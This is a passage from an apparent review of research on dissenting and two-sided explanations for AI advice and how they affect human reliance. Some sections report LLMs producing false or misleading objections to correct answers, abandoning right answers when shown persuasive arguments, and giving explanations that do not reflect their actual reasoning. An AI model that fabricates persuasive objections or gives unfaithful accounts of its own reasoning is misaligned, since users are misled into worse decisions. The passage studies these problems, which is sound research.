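All of this evidence comes from the model that made the recommendation, so it has that model's blind spots, which a second model might not share. If two classifiers *f* and *g* disagree on a case *x*, so that *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*), Reingold and colleagues call the explanation of *g*'s answer a dissenting explanation for *f*'s. The explanation can come from any explanation method, including LIME.

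Accurate models seldom disagree, because two models can give different answers on a case only if at least one is wrong. The share of cases on which they disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each wrong 12% of the time can disagree on at most 24% of cases, and usually disagree on fewer because they share some mistakes. For an experiment with people, Reingold and colleagues paired a linear model with a neural network trained on the same reviews, and the two disagreed on only 32 of about 320 test reviews.

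To get more dissent, they trained the second model to differ from the first. Their first formula, as printed, adds a penalty whenever the models disagree, which would teach the second model to imitate the first. The version they could actually use minimises the average over the training reviews of

ℓ(*g*(*x*), *y*) + λ ℓ(*g*(*x*), opposite of *f*(*x*)),

where *y* is the true label, ℓ measures the error of a prediction and λ sets how much disagreement matters. On reviews that the first model gets wrong, both terms reward the true answer. On reviews that it gets right, they pull in opposite directions, and at λ = 1 they have equal force. That may be why training became unstable when λ was 1 or more.

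The alternative is reweighting, which keeps the ordinary loss but multiplies it by 1 + λ on every review that the first model gets wrong. At λ = 50, each of those reviews counts as much as 51 reviews that the first model gets right. The table shows the results against a first model that made 38 errors on the test reviews. The last column can be calculated from the others because when two models disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right.

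| Training of the second model | Its accuracy | Disagreement | First model's errors corrected | Dissents that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement term, λ = 0 | 88.9% | 8.7% | 40.1% | 55% |
| Disagreement term, λ = 0.5 | 80.7% | 16.6% | 35.7% | 26% |
| Reweighting, λ = 0 | 85.9% | 8.7% | 28.4% | 39% |
| Reweighting, λ = 50 | 82.6% | 14.9% | 40.1% | 32% |

The two rows with λ = 0 are ordinary training and differ mainly in the number of reviews processed at a time. In both, dissent was a useful sign of error. The first model was wrong on 12% of all reviews but on 39% or 55% of those where the second model disagreed. Pushing for disagreement made dissent a less reliable sign. Heavy reweighting produced about 20 more dissents than ordinary training, but only four or five of them corrected an error. The disagreement term produced about 25 more dissents and slightly fewer corrections.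 In every row, the second model repeated most of the first model's errors and so did not dissent on them.

A general formula explains the dilution. If the first and second models have accuracies *A*₁ and *A*₂ and disagree on a share δ of cases, the share of dissents that are right is ½ + (*A*₂ − *A*₁)/(2δ). A second model that is less accurate than the first is therefore wrong in most of their disagreements. In a test on income data from Hawaii, the second model with the heaviest reweighting corrected 70% of the first model's errors, but it disagreed with the first on 56% of cases and was right on only 56% of all cases.

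To produce dissent on any chosen review, Reingold and colleagues also added the review to the training data with the opposite label and trained a new linear model. With 1,280 other training reviews, this flipped the answer 54% of the time. With 160, the single false label had more influence and flipped the answer 98.7% of the time, but the new model's overall accuracy fell to 78%. Retraining a neural network on only the chosen review flipped the answer for roughly 80% of test reviews and kept accuracy at about 88%.

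Training a model to flip the answer can produce reasons against any recommendation, but its disagreement is no longer a sign that the recommendation is wrong, as it can be when a model trained to get the right answer disagrees. If the method succeeded on all 320 test reviews, it would argue against 38 wrong answers and 282 right ones, so the first model would be wrong in 12% of dissents, the same as its overall error rate. The forced reasons may not be new either. Among the networks that flipped fastest, the most important words overlapped by about 95% with those of the original network, so the second opinion consisted largely of the first model's own evidence against its answer.

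### Changes that would have altered the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have led to a different recommendation. The method searches for the case *x*′ most similar to *x* for which *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*). In the pneumonia example, the explanation might be that the aid would not have recommended pneumonia treatment if the X-ray had shown no shadowing. Under the invented frequencies, 25% of patients with pneumonia and 85% of those without it have no shadowing, so the weight for that finding would change from +1.61 to −1.22, and the probability of pneumonia would fall from 78% to 17%.

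Whether such a sentence supports the advice or counts against it depends on how sure the doctor is of the fact. The counterfactual supports the diagnosis if the shadowing is obvious, but if the shadowing is faint, it shows that the recommendation rests on a doubtful reading. The patient's temperature is a better example. If the aid counts 37.8 °C and above as raised, a reading of 37.7 instead of 37.9 would have lowered the probability to 37% and changed the recommendation. Two thermometers could easily differ by that much, so the doctor has good reason to measure again.

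Removing the cough would also have changed the recommendation, so the system has to choose which counterfactual to show. Finding a counterfactual does not suggest an error, because nearly every case has at least one. The size of the change is more informative. If a tiny change would reverse the recommendation, the case lies close to the model's decision boundary, where mistakes are usually more common.

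An LLM can write a counterfactual about its own answer, but it may be false. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Zahra Dehghanighobadi and colleagues among the evidence that LLMs' explanations of their answers do not necessarily reflect how the models reached those answers. Designers can at least test a counterfactual by making the change it describes and running the model again.

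### Asking a language model for objections

Designers can also ask an LLM for objections. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a factual claim and ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. They asked it in one prompt to explain why the claim was true and in another to explain why it was false. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 an exam problem and another model's answer. They requested up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong.

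Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, used a gentler prompt that told GPT-4o to give one or two reasons why an answer might be wrong, even if it believed the answer, and to make clear that it still favoured that answer. They generated these reasons in advance for every option of every question, so a counter-explanation was ready whichever option their simulated AI recommended.

These prompts request an objection even when there is nothing to object to. The published examples show what the prompts produce when the answer is right.

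- *Neptune.* ChatGPT had to refute the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. It counted proposed missions as visits, and treated the fact that Neptune has 14 moons as contradicting "more than 13".
- *An integral.* DeepSeek V3 had to criticise a correct answer. It wrote that someone might misapply the symmetry rule, forget a factor of ½ or get the wrong sign in one step, which would lead to option B. It did not identify any of these errors in the answer.
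- *A child with laryngitis.* GPT-4o objected that laryngitis usually causes more hoarseness than the patient's "deeper or softer" voice suggested. The patient's record said "deeper, softer, or hoarse". GPT-4o also proposed tonsillitis, which was not one of the four options.

The objection about Neptune is false, and a careful reader can see why. The one about laryngitis leaves out the word that most supports the diagnosis, and a doctor would have to reread the record to notice. The one about the integral contains several true statements, but they are general warnings, phrased in calculus terms, about how anyone could get the problem wrong.

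Better models may write more convincing objections to right answers. Nikeghbal and colleagues had seven LLMs write arguments for the wrong options of 2,052 multiple-choice questions, and showed the arguments to models that had answered correctly. When models read their own unattributed arguments, they abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers. The models that were hardest to sway also tended to write more persuasive arguments. GPT-5.1, for example, abandoned 23.4% of its right answers and wrote 24.4% of the most effective arguments, when an equal share would have been 14%.

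The readers in that experiment were LLMs, so people may react differently, but the differences between topics probably apply to people too. Models abandoned 80.8% of correct answers about moral disputes and 20.9% in elementary mathematics, where a reader can check each step. An objection to correct advice should therefore do the most damage where users can't easily verify it.

A counterargument can be convincing without being well reasoned. In *ArgBench* (2026), three annotators rated counterarguments that four LLMs had written to 50 posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to dispute their opinions. The models, which had not been trained for the task, were slightly better at taking the opposing side than at supporting it with good arguments.

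### Letting the system find no fault

An objection is more informative if the system can decline to raise one. In Si and colleagues' study, ChatGPT occasionally did this by accident, arguing for the right side when told to argue for the wrong one, which gave users a strong clue. Designers can't count on this with newer models. In Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 refused only 0.1% of requests to defend a wrong option. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, refused 41.3%, but it did so slightly more often on questions it had got wrong than on those it had got right. Across all seven models, refusal rates on these two kinds of question differed by at most about six percentage points, so a refusal is weak evidence of whether the model knows the answer.

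Srinivasan and Thomason built a more deliberate version with Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered each question ten times, writing out its reasoning each time. The most common answer became the recommendation, and the share of runs that gave it became the confidence figure. For a counter-explanation, the system used the reasoning from a run that had reached the other answer, if there was one. The objection therefore came from a real attempt to answer the question, much as it does when two models disagree.

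When a model is run ten times, a single dissenting answer is weak evidence against the recommendation. A model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of giving at least one different answer in ten runs. Unless the system shows how many runs dissented, users can't tell whether an argument came from one run or four. If the model makes the same mistake in all ten runs, users see no objection, although that is when they most need one.

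Another approach is to ask an LLM whether it can find a fault, and to show the fault only if it reports one. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested this on database queries, some of which the researchers had altered to contain errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 64 of 75 faulty queries and 5 of 15 correct ones. It was therefore about 2.6 times as likely to flag a faulty query as a correct one, so a flag would raise a 20% chance of error to 39%. DeepSeek's reasoning model flagged 67 of the 75 faulty queries and none of the correct ones. Those rates would make its objections far more valuable, but with only 15 correct queries, its real rate of false alarms could be as high as 20%. These are older models, and newer ones may do better.

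False alarms seem to depend on a model's ability. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how well LLMs criticise their own use of software tools, found that weaker models often mistook correct steps for errors. The wording of the request matters too, because a model asked for three flaws will probably list three, however good the output is. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) asked a model to name three flaws in its own output, and noted that the model might list three points of style because it had no independent way to check the facts.

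*ACT as Human* (2025) found that a second model was only slightly better at criticising an answer than the model that gave it. The researchers had models flag suspicious labels in sets of images so that people could check them. On a set of about 50,000 images, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2,805 correct labels when it criticised its own work, and the best other model wrongly flagged 2,692. Random flagging would have wrongly flagged 4,866. On about 8,000 pictures of cars, the figures were 594 for GPT-4o, 514 for the best other model and 704 for random flagging. The comparison favours the second model, because the researchers picked the best one for each task.

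### Known weak spots

A system can also compare a case with cases on which it has failed before. The designers first test the system on cases with known answers and look for groups in which it makes more mistakes, such as patients over 90 or images from an unfamiliar scanner. They can also measure how far a new case lies from anything in the training data. When a case falls into one of these groups, the system reports this and, ideally, the error rate. A doctor might read that the system's diagnoses of pneumonia were wrong for 40% of past patients with known heart failure. This is direct evidence of how often the system fails, but it doesn't identify what is wrong with this patient's diagnosis.

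The fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues gives an idea of how useful it could be to object when evidence is missing. ChatGPT's ordinary explanations, which chose a side, gave the right verdict for 80.4% of claims when the retrieved paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence and for 67.6% when they did not. Evidence was missing for 37 of the 200 claims. If the system had objected to its verdict on those 37, it would have objected to about 12 of its 44 errors and about 25 of its 156 right answers. Errors would have been only 1.7 times as likely as right answers to draw an objection, and almost three-quarters of the errors would have drawn none.

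A real system would do worse, since it can't detect missing evidence with certainty. Still, the objection would be true whenever it was correctly applied, and users could act on it by searching for more evidence. A hospital that knows its aid's weak spots in more detail might find groups with much higher error rates. But if those groups are small, the objections still won't cover most mistakes.

### True reasons and faithful reasons

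Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. A faithful explanation can still give a false reason. The skin-lesion tool's explanations are faithful by design, because the weights it displays are the ones that determine the diagnosis. But if the tool detects irregular streaks where there are none, its explanation will include those streaks as a reason.

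Objections written by an LLM usually aren't based on how the recommendation was reached. Palod and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 criticise answers from a different model, DeepSeek R1, and gave it only the question and the answer, so its criticism could match R1's reasoning only by coincidence. Including R1's written reasoning might not have helped much. Palod and colleagues cite several studies in which models' written reasoning did not faithfully reflect how they reached their answers, and evidence that whether the written steps are correct is only loosely related to whether the answer is. If so, a mistake in the steps is weaker evidence against the answer than it appears.

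Faithfulness to the model's reasoning matters less for objections about the case than for objections about the model. A patient's swollen ankles are a reason to consider heart failure whether or not the aid took them into account. But if the message says the aid overlooked her ankles when it had already allowed for them, the doctor may wrongly decide that the recommendation is worthless. Designers who can't verify how a model reached its answer can avoid this problem by writing objections only about the case.

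Giving ChatGPT Wikipedia paragraphs raised the accuracy of its ordinary explanations from 59.5% to 78.0% in an experiment by Si and colleagues. But when a prompt demands an argument for one side and that side is wrong, better sources can't make the argument sound, because any argument that firmly reaches a false conclusion must contain a false statement or a bad inference. One claim in the experiment wrongly ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third for career wins. Given the same paragraphs, ChatGPT wrote that he was fifth when told to refute the claim and third when told to support it.

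Reasons why an answer *might* be wrong don't have to be false, which may be why the criticism of the integral contained so many true statements. But such reasons also contain much less information. A user with the sources can quickly find that Torre was fifth, but no source can settle whether someone might have made a mistake in a calculation. The user would have to redo the calculation, and users who could do that would hardly need the aid.

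## Experiments that show the case for and against together

An imperfect objection may be more useful to users if they can compare it with the case for the advice. Reingold and colleagues tested this with hotel reviews on which their two models disagreed, though the models had not been trained to disagree.

### A second opinion on hotel reviews

Online participants judged which of 20 Chicago hotel reviews were genuine. People who had seen only the hotel's name and website wrote the fake ones. Every participant received tips for spotting fakes, a warning that the AI was sometimes wrong, and a recommendation from one AI model, which was wrong on 8 of the 20 reviews. One group saw nothing else. Another also saw highlights on the words that favoured the recommendation. A third group saw those highlights and then a statement that a second model predicted the opposite, with that model's own highlights.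 The last group saw words for and against the recommendation in two colours, all taken from the first model. The analysis covered 178 people, about 45 in each group.

People who saw opposing evidence from a second model accepted wrong recommendations less often than people who saw only supporting highlights (p < 0.001). They also accepted them less often than people who saw both supporting and opposing evidence from one model (p = 0.009), so extra highlighting alone probably doesn't explain the result. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

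However, the dissenting message contained both a verdict and reasons, and no group saw that verdict without the reasons, so the verdict itself may have caused most of the effect. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite earlier research in which a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not the AI was right.

Reingold and colleagues later had 45 other people judge the same reviews without AI. They were right 61% of the time, and none of the groups with AI differed significantly from that. The AI did change which answers people gave, but adding the dissent seems to have roughly cancelled its influence. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa between the unaided people and the model was 0.115, and it rose to 0.34 for people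 given a supporting explanation. With the dissent added, agreement was close to the unaided level, and answers differed significantly from those of unaided people on only one of the 20 reviews.

To estimate the size of the effect, we assume that people in each group called about half the reviews genuine and were about 61% accurate. The kappa values then imply that people with a supporting explanation accepted about 73% of right recommendations and 58% of wrong ones, while unaided people gave the same answers as the model in about 64% and 43% of those cases. If people shown a dissenting explanation behaved like unaided people, the dissent lowered acceptance of wrong advice by about 15 percentage points and of right advice by about 9. The discrimination measure *d*′ would have risen only from about 0.4 to 0.5, a difference well within the error of such an estimate.

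Reingold and colleagues argue that overall accuracy would have dropped if people had only become more sceptical. But when advice is right just 60% of the time, that drop would be small. A message that lowered acceptance of right and wrong advice by 12 percentage points each would reduce accuracy by 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 12, or 2.4 points. An experiment with 45 people per group could easily fail to detect a difference of that size.

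The advice was this poor because of how the researchers chose the reviews. The first model was right on 87% of the full test set, but the researchers drew from the 32 reviews on which the two models disagreed and tried to balance right and wrong recommendations. Given the estimated drops of 15 and 9 points, dissent starts to do harm when the advice is right more than 15/24 of the time, or about 60%, which is roughly how accurate the advice in the experiment was. If people reacted the same way to dissent on every review in the test set, their accuracy would fall by about six points.

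A real system would show dissent only where the models disagree, so the first model's accuracy on those cases matters more. It was wrong on at least 8 of the 32. If it was wrong on exactly 8, which would explain why the researchers ended up with 8 wrong recommendations and 12 right ones, it was right 75% of the time when the second model disagreed. (The models' reported overall accuracies of 87% and 79% would imply about 90%, which is hard to reconcile with 8 errors.) At 75%, showing the dissent would still lower accuracy on those reviews by about three points.

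A better second model could reverse this. In the training experiments in the previous section, the first model was right on only 45% or 61% of the reviews where an ordinarily trained second model disagreed. If users reacted the same way, their accuracy on those reviews would rise by about four points in the 45% case and stay almost unchanged in the 61% case.

Users may also take agreement between an AI's assessments as a sign that its advice is right. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. Some people saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. People who could see that the assessments agreed followed the advice more often, but seeing disagreement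 did not change people's decisions.

Neither agreement nor disagreement was related to accuracy in that experiment, so people should not have been swayed by the agreement, though they were right to ignore the disagreement. The influence of agreement is a problem for a system that shows a second model's answer on every case. In the tests by Reingold and colleagues, the second model repeated most of the first model's errors. On those cases, users would see two models give the same wrong answer and might accept it more readily than if they had seen only one.

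### Arguments for and against a claim

Si and colleagues used written arguments instead of highlighted words. They asked 80 online participants, in five groups of 16, to judge whether each of 20 claims was true. Half were true. The claims came from a collection written to fool readers, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten relevant Wikipedia paragraphs per claim. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, and a fourth saw that explanation and the paragraphs. The last group saw a two-sided explanation, with ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim side by side.

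ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the 200 claims. The first two columns of figures below are the published results, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Accuracy over all claims | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 58% | 0.25 |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 74% | 0.91 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 76% | 0.74 |
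| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 69% | 0.76 |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 77% | 0.95 |

The one-sided explanation helped people when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than people who had seen nothing. Compared with the one-sided explanation, the two-sided explanation raised people's accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. Both changes were statistically significant. At those rates, the two-sided explanation improves overall accuracy only if ChatGPT's own accuracy is below 21/(21 + 14), or 60%, and it was 78%. Over 1,000 such claims, people would judge 46 more correctly among the 220 that ChatGPT got wrong and 109 fewer among the 780 it got right, which would lower their overall accuracy by about six points.

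Showing both sides only on the weakest cases would not have been enough either. When the ten paragraphs lacked some of the necessary evidence, ChatGPT was still right 67.6% of the time, above the break-even accuracy. Showing both sides on every claim would be worthwhile if following a wrong verdict were more than about 2.4 times as bad as abandoning a right one, as might be the case with a dangerous medical rumour.

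Each group had only 16 people, so all these figures are imprecise. Given how much individual scores varied, the true break-even accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 85%. The two-sided explanation probably, but not certainly, did more harm than good overall.

*d*′ was almost the same with the two-sided explanation (0.76) as with the one-sided explanation (0.74). People were about equally good at telling ChatGPT's right verdicts from its wrong ones, but they accepted both kinds of verdict less often with the two-sided explanation. The paragraphs raised *d*′ more than the second argument did, although that difference could also be due to chance.

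The group that saw both arguments never saw ChatGPT's own verdict, so they had to choose between the arguments, whereas people given a one-sided explanation could copy the verdict. Some of the drop from 87% to 73% may therefore come from withholding the verdict rather than from adding the opposing argument. Showing both arguments and also stating which side ChatGPT favoured might lead to a smaller drop when the AI is right, but people would probably also correct fewer of its mistakes.

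### How people chose between the sides

Participants wrote down how they reached their decisions. With two-sided explanations, they most often compared the strength of the arguments (41.8% of the reasons given). One person found a refutation "more logically sound", and another thought a supporting argument was trying too hard to make the claim true. This method works only when the true side has the better argument, but ChatGPT could invent a convincing fact for the false side, as it did about Joe Torre.

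Another 26.9% of the reasons relied on both arguments pointing to the same answer. One false claim was about the price of the only verified original sled from *Citizen Kane*. The argument for the claim began by calling it true, but both arguments acknowledged that there was more than one sled, so readers could tell the claim was false. Part of the benefit therefore came from ChatGPT's failure to argue for the wrong side.

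People also found reasons against ChatGPT's verdict in its one-sided explanations. When they judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself (40.7%). For example, ChatGPT rejected a true claim that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation named the Massachusetts town where he died and the Bronx cemetery where he was buried. One participant noted that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. A supporting explanation can thus expose an error when its reasons don't fit its conclusion, as people originally hoped explanations would. But participants caught too few of these contradictions to make up for the wrong explanations that persuaded them.

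The two-sided explanation was not significantly better than the Wikipedia paragraphs, whether ChatGPT's verdict was right or wrong. The paragraphs took longer to read, about 2.5 minutes per claim compared with 1.0 for the one-sided explanation. People who had both the paragraphs and the one-sided explanation took 2.7 minutes and were not significantly more accurate than people with only the paragraphs. Si and colleagues conclude that reading the retrieved passages is more reliable when mistakes have serious consequences.

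### A later test with GPT-4

Si and colleagues used a mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) ran a similar test with GPT-4. They asked 192 people to answer two-option questions that are hard without specialist knowledge. GPT-4 had answered 75% of these questions correctly, and the participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. Everyone could then discuss the question freely with the model.

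The results resembled those with GPT-3.5. Reading both arguments raised accuracy on questions that GPT-4 got wrong but gave no overall advantage. If the overall change was close to zero, the loss on each question that GPT-4 got right must have been about a third of the gain on each question it got wrong, which puts the break-even accuracy near 75%. That is better than the 60% in the earlier experiment, perhaps because people could ask the model about weak points in its arguments. But "no overall advantage" could include a small gain or loss, so the two estimates may not really differ.

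This version of GPT-4 also dates from mid-2023. Newer models are right more often, which raises the accuracy that a two-sided explanation has to beat. If they also argue more persuasively for wrong answers, as the results of Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest, two-sided explanations would reduce people's accuracy more when the AI is right. But a better model could also write a clearer and more accurate case against its own mistakes. We can't tell from either experiment which effect is larger today.

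### Explanations that argue against the user's choice

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested contrastive explanations in the older sense, which mention an alternative but defend the AI's choice. The explanations were meant to teach people by correcting the mistake they were likely to make.

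The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was a 62-year-old retiree who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. One group read that many people would choose resistance training for her but that the AI suggested pilates. They also read that resistance training might build more muscle but pilates would do more for her flexibility. The comparison group saw only the reasons for pilates. The researchers identified the popular alternative with a model they had trained on the choices of other laypeople.

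Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned kind of help, then five more alone. The simulated AI was right on about 71% of the 14 questions with help. Contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance, as people followed wrong suggestions 58% of the time with both these and ordinary explanations. Overall accuracy was also similar, at 56% with contrastive explanations and 58% with ordinary ones, compared with 31% for people without AI.

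The difference appeared in the last five questions, where people who had seen contrastive explanations scored 47%, compared with 39% for people who had seen ordinary ones and 32% for people who had never had AI, after adjustment for their first five answers. The gain over ordinary explanations was statistically significant but was less than half a question. The improvement was larger for people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking. The test came straight after the training, so we don't know how long the improvement lasts.

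The experiment's design helps explain why over-reliance did not fall. The alternative was never the right answer. When the AI was right, the alternative was a common mistake. When the AI was wrong, it suggested that common mistake, and the alternative was the next most likely one. Anyone who doubted a wrong suggestion and switched to the alternative would still have been wrong, and the explanation described the AI's choice as the better of the two. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing whether over-reliance falls when the alternative is better than the AI's suggestion.

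Another group chose an exercise before seeing the AI's suggestion, and the explanation then compared the suggestion with their own choice. Asking for an answer first often reduces over-reliance, as in the earlier experiment on meals, but this group followed 59% of the wrong suggestions. The explanation told people why their own choice was inferior instead of giving reasons against the AI's suggestion, and the researchers think this undid the benefit of choosing first. People in this group also felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw the comparison before deciding.

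Better skills might eventually protect people against bad advice, since someone who understands exercise can recognise a poor suggestion, but this protection did not appear during the 14 questions with AI. Designers who want people to learn have some reason to choose this kind of explanation. To get people to reject wrong advice now, they would need to present the alternative fairly and make sure it is sometimes right.

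### What people learn from wrong explanations

If a question has only two possible answers, one side of every two-sided explanation argues for the wrong one. Users may therefore read a lot of bad reasoning, even when the advice is right. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) examined how bad reasoning affects people by attaching wrong explanations to right answers.

Their 160 participants, 40 in each group, classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. GPT-4o told some participants the style and gave some of these an explanation too. The stated style was always right, but some explanations were wrong and described features of a different style. After 12 buildings, everyone classified six more without help and then described the three styles in their own words. A language model scored the descriptions.

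| Group | First 12 buildings | Six more without help | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Because the advice was always right, the AI groups could have scored 100% on the first 12 buildings by accepting it every time. People given wrong explanations rejected correct advice significantly more often than those given correct explanations (14% vs. 7.5% of the time). So wrong explanations can cause people to under-rely on correct advice.

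The longer-term harm is less certain. On the six later buildings, people who had seen wrong explanations scored nine points lower than people who had seen correct ones. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value was 0.085, which Spitzer and colleagues count as significant because they set their threshold at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. The difference from people who had received only the advice was two points and could easily be chance. The wrong explanations seem mainly to have failed to teach what correct ones would have taught. The evidence of harm was clearer in the descriptions, where people with wrong explanations scored significantly lower than people with advice alone.

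Readers of a two-sided explanation at least know that one of the arguments must be wrong, so they may absorb less of it. But they may not find out which one. A fact-checker who reads both that Joe Torre ranks third and that he ranks fifth could remember either number a week later. Designers could reduce this risk by telling users the right answer if it eventually becomes known.

### Evidence instead of arguments

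The paragraphs in the ChatGPT experiment helped people without arguing for either side. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) examined how people use such material alongside AI advice. They gave 208 online participants eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty figure and two documents they could click to open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

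One group also saw an explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which listed the passages that had made the AI more or less certain and so resembled a two-sided explanation. For a claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as was used to build it, the list included a headline that contradicted the claim and phrases that matched the claim. The remaining group saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty figure. The *d*′ values below are calculated from the published percentages, counting a decision to do more research as a rejection of the verdict.

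| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | *d*′ | Opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of the AI's uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 1.03 | 55% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 0.98 | 57% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 0.98 | 83% |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the AI's verdicts. People who read about the AI's uncertainty used slightly fewer verdicts, both right and wrong, so even if these small differences are real, they look like general caution. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory and confusing, perhaps because they listed matching phrases without indicating which ones mattered.

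Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source. Only three people opened no documents. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which people clicked on only 10% to 28% of the links that came with AI answers. They suggest that people read more here because the documents were on the same screen, which fits the idea that people check advice when checking takes little effort. People who saw an explanation opened fewer documents than people who didn't, which suggests that some treated the explanation as a substitute for reading.

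Every group had the documents, however, so the experiment can't show that the documents were what kept people from accepting wrong verdicts. The certainty figure clearly influenced participants, who used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that certainty was unrelated to accuracy. Participants also tended to trust documents that contained statistics, even though the researchers had hidden who wrote them.

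In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using the full reference document, a few retrieved passages or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages did about as well as people with the full document and finished sooner. The explanations were also quick to use, but people relied on them too much and were less accurate, especially when the answers were long. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

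Source material does not always correct a mistaken belief, though. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. GPT-4 also gave one group guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. People who look for evidence themselves may look mainly for confirmation, as Koriat and colleagues found people do when searching their own memories. A counter-explanation could point them to the passage that contradicts the answer, but only if the system can find it.

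## Experiments that show reasons against only when trust is high

In an experiment that measured trust after every decision, Srinivasan and Thomason found that doctors accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when they trusted it highly, but only 8% when they trusted it less. Because this error was about three times as common when trust was high, reasons against the advice could prevent more errors then. When doctors had little trust in the AI, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times, and reasons against the advice would probably have led them to reject even more. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tested an assistant that gives reasons against its recommendation only when trust is high, and reasons for it only when trust is low.

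### Thirty decisions with a trust rating after each

Each participant worked through 30 problems online. For each one, they chose an answer, saw the AI's answer with a confidence figure, and then gave a final answer. The screen immediately showed whether they and the AI had been right. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task, based on everything so far. That rating counted as their trust at the start of the next problem.

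Laypeople with at least an undergraduate degree answered two-option school science questions, such as whether low pH or strong polarity makes water good at dissolving salts. Doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients. Without AI, the laypeople were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%.

The AI was simulated by a program that drew a confidence figure between 50% and 95% for each problem and gave the right answer with that probability. On the science questions, this calibrated adviser was right 71% of the time. Some laypeople instead had an overconfident adviser, which was right 64% of the time but displayed confidence figures that were too high.

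In each of these three settings, one group never saw counter-explanations. A second saw one whenever the AI disagreed with their first answer. A third saw them only when their latest trust rating was 9 or 10. Each group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. GPT-4o wrote the counter-explanations, using the gentle prompt described earlier.

The program randomized whether each answer was right, so a person's trust was unrelated to the quality of the next recommendation. Outside the laboratory, people may trust an aid more on the kinds of cases it handles well, which would make high trust a poorer sign that they need a warning.

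### Results at high trust

Across the three settings, counter-explanations shown when trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and total inappropriate reliance by 19–36%, and raised accuracy by 8–20%. Total inappropriate reliance is the over-reliance rate plus the under-reliance rate. These measures cover only problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

Srinivasan and Thomason do not say whether these changes are relative or in percentage points. For the doctors, a cut of 10–23 points would lower over-reliance from 26% to between 3% and 16%, while a relative cut of 10–23% would leave it between 20% and 23%. Percentage points seem more likely because the groups are small. Twenty doctors with 30 problems each would initially disagree with about 150 wrong diagnoses. If a quarter of those came when trust was high, the doctors would accept about ten of them, and a relative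 cut of 10–23% would amount to one or two cases.

The largest fall in total inappropriate reliance (36%) is greater than the largest fall in over-reliance (23%), so on either reading, under-reliance must also have fallen in at least one setting. People there who read reasons against correct advice rejected it less often than people who read nothing, which caution alone can't explain.

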